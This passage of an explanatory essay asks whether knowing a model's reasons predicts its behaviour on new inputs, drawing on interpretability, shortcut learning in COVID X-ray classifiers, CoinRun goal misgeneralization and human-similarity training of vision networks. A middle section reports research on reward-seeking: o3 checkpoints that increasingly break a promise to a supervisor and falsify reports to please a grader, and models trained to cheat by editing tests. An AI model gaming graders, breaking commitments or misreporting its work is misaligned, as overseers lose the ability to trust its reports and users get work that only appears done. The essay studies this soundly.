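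For most purposes, they have to compare a model's internal activity with what people do. Shah and colleagues point out that this requires a *linking hypothesis*, an assumption about which measurement of a model corresponds to which measurement of people. For example, researchers often assume that people take longer to read a word if a language model finds it more surprising:

surprisal = −log p(word | the words before it)

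With a base-2 logarithm, a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. Surprisal has predicted some features of how people process sentences, but larger models, which usually predict text better, don't necessarily predict reading times better. The results can also depend on which layer of the model researchers use. The same model may therefore look human-like under one linking hypothesis and not under another.

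### How much of a model researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Even in those cases, they found only a small part of what the model was doing. The second network copies the model imperfectly, and it doesn't explain how the model selects the earlier words it draws information from. If a bank used this method and found no feature for religion in its loan model, the feature might still exist in the part the method missed.

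Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may reveal less. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

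Lindsey says that translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic describes one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which involves training Claude to put its own internal activity into readable words. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in some of its model monitors, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

A translation can be wrong in the same way as any other stated reason. If a translation mentioned an applicant's religion, the bank would still need to test whether changing the religion in the application, or the corresponding activity inside the model, changed the decision.

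## Whether different reasons predict behavior on new kinds of input

If a hospital found that its X-ray software was responding to a label in the corner of the image, it could use that knowledge to predict which patients the software would get wrong. Similarly, the parcel program relied on red stickers, so it was bound to fail wherever the stickers were misleading. Someone who knew this could have predicted problems at the second depot before the program processed any parcels there.

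But it takes a lot of work to find out a model's reasons, and very little to measure its accuracy. For this purpose, the reasons are worth measuring only if they improve on the forecast that accuracy already gives. With enough models, researchers could test this by fitting

accuracy on new data = a + b × (accuracy on familiar data) + c × (difference from people)

where the last term is any measure taken on familiar inputs, such as error consistency. If c turns out to be about zero, the measure adds nothing. Knowing the reasons might also forecast which inputs will go wrong, and a single accuracy figure can't do that at all.

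### How much accuracy already predicts

A model's accuracy on familiar data can strongly predict its accuracy on new data, even when its reasons are unknown. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on data from a different source. The two were strongly correlated for everyday photographs, satellite images, wildlife pictures and a task of judging which way an object is turned. This held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. So someone choosing a model for new photographs can often pick the one that is most accurate on the old ones.

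The correlation was weaker for some artificially damaged images and for microscope images of tissue. Even a strong correlation can leave a lot unexplained. If one model is right 60% of the time and another 95%, the second will probably do better on almost any data, and a comparison with many such pairs will show a high correlation. When models have equal accuracy, the correlation doesn't help predict which will do better on new kinds of input. The copies of BERT that did equally well on ordinary sentence pairs had very different scores on HANS, and the copies of ResNet-50 differed in a similar way on pixelated images.

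A strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and new inputs doesn't show that their reasons are irrelevant. If all the models in a comparison rely on similar cues, they will lose accuracy on the same kinds of input, and their scores will fall close to a line. A model that relies on different cues could fall far from that line, but the comparison may not have included one.

### X-rays from new hospitals

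In 2020, several groups reported AI systems that could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined such systems with methods for explaining a network's output. They found that the systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and that they failed on X-rays from new hospitals.

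DeGrave and colleagues blame how researchers obtained the training data, which they call a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. If the X-rays of infected patients mostly come from one set of hospitals and those of healthy patients from another, anything that differs between the hospitals will predict the diagnosis, such as the style of the text markers or the position of the patient's shoulders. An older pneumonia classifier had similarly learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

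Testing at a new hospital isn't enough to rule this out, as DeGrave and colleagues point out. If the new hospital has the same quirk, the system will pass, and its users will wrongly conclude that it recognises the disease.

Researchers can sometimes look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic system on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each look for one possible shortcut, such as the sharpness of the image. If a classifier can tell infected patients from healthy ones better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The classifiers found usable differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together. These results describe the data, so a system trained on COVIDx might still ignore sharpness. But they give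 a hospital something specific to check, which a high test score on COVIDx would not.

The X-ray systems are memorable because they failed. Nobody has collected the systems that used equally strange cues and caused no trouble, so we can't use famous cases like this to estimate how often a strange cue leads to failure.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the coin example, researchers could predict individual failures. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin"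 and "run to the right" worked equally well. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often missed it and ran on to the end of the level.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes a rerun with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The extra 3.63 points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by counting how often their agent would have touched an invisible coin. It missed real coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, so it may not have ignored the real ones completely.

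Someone who knew that the agent was running right could have predicted which coins it would miss in the new levels, which was not possible from its training score alone. Changing the training also changed the result as this explanation predicts. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another rerun, in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of a training level and the agent learned to find it anywhere in a test level. Running to the end no longer always earned the reward in training, and an agent that looked for the coin could also find it in places where no training level had put one.

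### Setting the grader against the user

Language models also learn by reinforcement, often from an automatic *grader* that scores their work, for example by running tests on their code. A model could learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency *reward-seeking*. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want.

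To separate them, Højmark and colleagues created a cue conflict. In the images of cats with elephant skin, shape and texture pointed to different labels. Here, the users' preferences and the grader's point to different coding styles. The researchers chose style details that don't affect whether the code works, such as single or double quotation marks.

To teach the model what each party preferred, the researchers trained it further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and blog posts. These described the preferences but not how AI models behaved, so the model couldn't just copy an example. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might not believe them, or might recognise a test. One model that did read them in a prompt sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

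They trained two copies of each model. In one, the grader prefers feature f and the users prefer the alternative. In the other, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers it) − (rate of f when the users prefer it)

If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero. The opposition matters because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might infer that users shared it. (For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues converted the rates to log-odds first, so that features which are nearly always or nearly never present would be comparable with the rest.)

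They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, except with the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The original model had also leaned towards the grader.

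They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one training run. These versions had no safety training, so they weren't the o3 the public used. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader in conflicts with users, with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional European law. When two of those other parties conflicted, the balance between them changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

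### From quotation marks to broken promises

Højmark and colleagues used the result from a harmless choice between quotation marks to make a prediction about honesty. In their test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the task. They expected the later version of o3 to depend more on what it had learned about the grader. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

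| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewards. The late version followed the grader, and the same pattern appeared in a second test about falsifying reports. A difference in how two versions chose quotation marks correctly predicted which one's honesty would depend more on the grader, and this kind of forecast would make reasons worth measuring.

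However, this is only one successful forecast about two versions, and the late version differed from the early one in many other ways. For example, it might have absorbed the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, and none accounted for the rise in the coding tests. The small changes in the other conflicts are also evidence against better absorption, because a model that had only become better at absorbing documents should have responded more to all the parties.

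Another problem with the images with conflicting shape and texture was that texture covered more of the picture. Similarly, documents about the grader could be more convincing than documents about users. The researchers matched the two sets for length and style but couldn't be sure they were equally persuasive. A difference in persuasiveness would affect how strongly any one version seemed to favour the grader, but it wouldn't explain why later versions favoured it more, since all of them learned from the same documents.

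A second group of models gives some independent support. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks in which they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. So the versions that cheated on tests also followed the grader more on this feature of style, where there was nothing to cheat on.

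The cheating itself carried over less completely to other tasks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which seems to describe the same pair of models, reports that they also cheated in a chess test but sometimes missed shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers. Someone who knew that the models cheated at coding could therefore have predicted some of their behaviour elsewhere, but would have overestimated how much they would cheat.

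In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result would be hard to interpret, because they had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. Either Olmo's reinforcement learning didn't produce reward-seeking, or training on the documents didn't work. For now, the evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks.

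### Why more varied training might not help

Moving the coin around fixed the agent's behavior because running right stopped earning reward. The same fix may not work for reward-seeking. A model that correctly works out what the grader rewards will score well wherever the coin is, so training won't penalise it.

Varied training might even make reward-seeking more likely. Some researchers study this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population. If training made each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward, the simplest form of the equation would be

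change in a trait's share = Cov(trait, reward) / (average reward)

where the trait is 1 for answers that have it and 0 for the rest. Suppose half of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these earn 0.8 on average, compared with 0.6 for the others. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.7, so the share rises by 0.07, from 50% to 57%.

Training can reinforce a trait that didn't earn the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait, which had no effect on the reward, still became more common if good actions tended to have it and less common if bad ones did. A trait that no action displayed could not spread. A model could pick up a shortcut in its behaviour this way, much as the horse classifier learned to rely on the tag in the corner of the photographs.

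Variety in training tasks matters because a general strategy is reinforced on all of them, while a specialised one is reinforced only where it applies. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds, and each round in which a strategy succeeds multiplies its weight by 1.01. At the start, a specialised habit for each type of task has 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking, which is the general strategy.

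- With one type of task, both strategies grow by a factor of about 21,000, and the habit keeps its advantage.
- With 100 types of task, each habit gets only ten rounds and grows by a factor of 1.1. Reward-seeking gets all 1,000 rounds and ends with about 19 times the weight of any habit.

*Physics of RL* uses a more careful toy model and similarly concludes that enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however unlikely it was at the start. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and report that it held up across several training set-ups and models. Such measurements could help test whether variety has the effect the toy model predicts.

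The argument depends on practice in one environment carrying over to the others, as a comment on *Physics of RL* points out. It also applies to every general strategy, including working out what the user wants. If the grader always rewarded what users wanted, variety would help that strategy and reward-seeking equally. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where the grader rewards something else, such as code that passes the tests without doing the job. Which strategy becomes dominant may also depend on which was more common before reinforcement learning began, a question Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines. The o3 results fit the theory but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later points in one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety.

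### Differences that predict little

Vision networks' preference for texture over shape is their best-known difference from people, but it has been a poor guide to how they cope with new images. Training a network on photographs in the style of paintings makes it choose shape over texture much more often. Yet networks trained this way did little or no better on Doshi and colleagues' rearranged pictures, and people found their late-stage metamers just as hard to recognise.

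Training on painted styles may still help a network with damaged or unusual images. But this training also shows the network many altered pictures, so any benefit could come from that practice rather than from the changed preference. The preference is also unstable, since making the background of the test images white reversed it in an ordinary ResNet-50. A score that depends so much on one set of images is unlikely to predict much about how a network handles others.

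A more basic objection is that a cue can be reliable even if people don't use it. Suppose a program detects a disease from a faint change in the bone that no radiologist can see. If the disease causes the change, the program should work at any hospital with similar equipment, even though its reasons are nothing like a radiologist's. Similarly, the faint pixel patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied can look like noise to people, but they helped a network classify ordinary photographs.

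Predicting how a model will behave on new kinds of input requires knowing which cue it uses and whether that cue will still go with the right answer. Knowing that the model uses different cues from people doesn't directly establish either. It does hint at the second, because people have used their cues in many settings, and a cue that often failed would probably not have lasted. But people use risky cues too. They could often guess the actions in Aglinskas and Anzellotti's videos from the background alone, and a misleading background might fool them.

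Researchers can predict a model's behavior well when they know which cue it relies on and whether the new inputs separate that cue from meaning. Schröder and colleagues guessed that models relied on surface wording when rating moral scenarios, so they made edits that separated wording from meaning. The models' ratings went wrong largely where they expected.

### Training networks on human similarity judgments

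Comparisons between existing models can't isolate the effect of reasons, because the models differ in many other ways. A more direct test is to make one model's reasons more human-like and see whether it performs better on new data. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did something close to this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They changed which images a network treats as similar, which should affect what it bases its answers on.

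The researchers started with the THINGS collection of odd-one-out choices, made by 12,340 people. These choices cover only 1,854 objects, too few to train a large network, so they used them to adjust a "teacher", a large version of SigLIP. They stretched and mixed its features until its choices matched people's 61.7% of the time, up from 44.2% and close to the human ceiling of 66.7%. They also fitted the teacher to estimated probabilities instead of single choices, so that it would learn which decisions people find close.

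The teacher then judged new images. The researchers sorted more than a million ImageNet photographs into groups that the teacher treated as similar, and drew ten million sets of three, each with two photographs from one group and one from another. They trained other networks, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's judgments by minimising

loss = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the teacher's probability that pair i is the most similar of the three pairs, and q_i is the student's. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. A penalty kept each student's weights near their original values, so that it wouldn't forget what it had already learned.

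The training rearranged the students' representations. Before it, an ordinary vision transformer represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, because of their colour, texture or background; afterwards, it represented them as similar to other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues also collected new judgments from 473 people. On sets of three objects from very different categories, the students matched the majority choice between 35% and 57% of the time before training and between 66% and 69% afterwards. Individual people matched it 62% of the time.

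### Gains on shifted data

One test of new data, BREEDS, trains a classifier on some members of a category and checks whether it recognises others. It might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then be shown poodles. Every student improved on all four versions. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong. The average gain was smaller for corrupted images (1.8 points) and for drawings, sculptures and other renditions (1.4 points), and SigLIP students got slightly worse at both. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger network, gained little or nothing on tests of this kind and sometimes lost accuracy.

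The students also became more accurate on familiar images, gaining an average of 1.5 points on the ordinary ImageNet test with corrected labels. Given the correlation Miller and colleagues found, we would therefore expect some of the improvement on shifted data from any better network. The gain on ImageNet-A was nearly four times as large, but that doesn't prove it had another cause, since a small gain on easy images can go with a larger one on hard images.

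### Human-like reasons or extra information

The students learned from a strong teacher as well as from people, so Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the training with a teacher they had not adjusted to human judgments. The table shows how often three students matched human choices in the THINGS collection, where random guessing would match 33% of the time.

| Student | Before training | Unadjusted teacher | Human-adjusted teacher |
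|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 35% | 47% | 60% |
| SigLIP | 43% | 46% | 63% |
| DINOv2 | 51% | 49% | 62% |

The human data clearly made the student models' choices more human-like, although the vision transformer got about half of its improvement from the teacher alone. The two kinds of training also led to different representations. The vision transformer trained with the unadjusted teacher seemed to rely more on superficial features such as colour and style. Where the two versions disagreed, every participant in a follow-up experiment agreed more with the one that had learned from human judgments.

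The human data mattered less for practical performance, which the researchers tested by having the students learn a new category from one labelled picture. Most of the gain remained without any human judgments, so it came from the teacher and the training method. Adding the human data gave a small further improvement in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. This control only covers learning from few examples. The same comparison on BREEDS and ImageNet-A would better show whether human-like reasons help with shifted data.

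Two other facts make it harder to attribute the BREEDS gains to human-like reasons. BREEDS and the sets of three used in training both take their pictures from ImageNet, so a student may have learned that poodles belong with Dalmatians before it was tested on generalising from one to the other. Also, a network trained from random weights on only the teacher's similarity judgments did as well as the pretrained students on two of the four versions of BREEDS, though it did far worse on other tests. This suggests that the judgments contain much of the information needed for BREEDS, namely which things belong to the same broad category.

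When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained the teacher network itself on the judgments, it improved on BREEDS. They see this as a sign that the human adjustment matters. That is a natural explanation, since the teacher couldn't have learned much from its own unadjusted features. But how they chose the sets of three could also have helped. When they drew the photographs at random instead of by group, the students gained much less in one-picture learning. Choosing them by ImageNet's labels worked as well as using the teacher's groups.

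Training students directly on people's choices in the THINGS collection, without the large set of new images, usually made them worse at learning from a single picture on ImageNet. These students also matched human judgments less well than students that had learned from the teacher. A small set of human answers may teach a network to imitate those answers without giving it a representation that works elsewhere.

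In a sense, human similarity judgments are extra information, since they record which differences between objects people have found worth noticing. To test whether the human source matters, researchers could adjust a second teacher to equally detailed similarities from another source, such as biological family trees for animals and materials for artefacts. This teacher would put a whale near a cow and a wooden spoon near a wooden chair. If its students performed just as well on shifted data, the benefit would come from a consistent system of categories, and people's way of grouping things would be only one of several that work.
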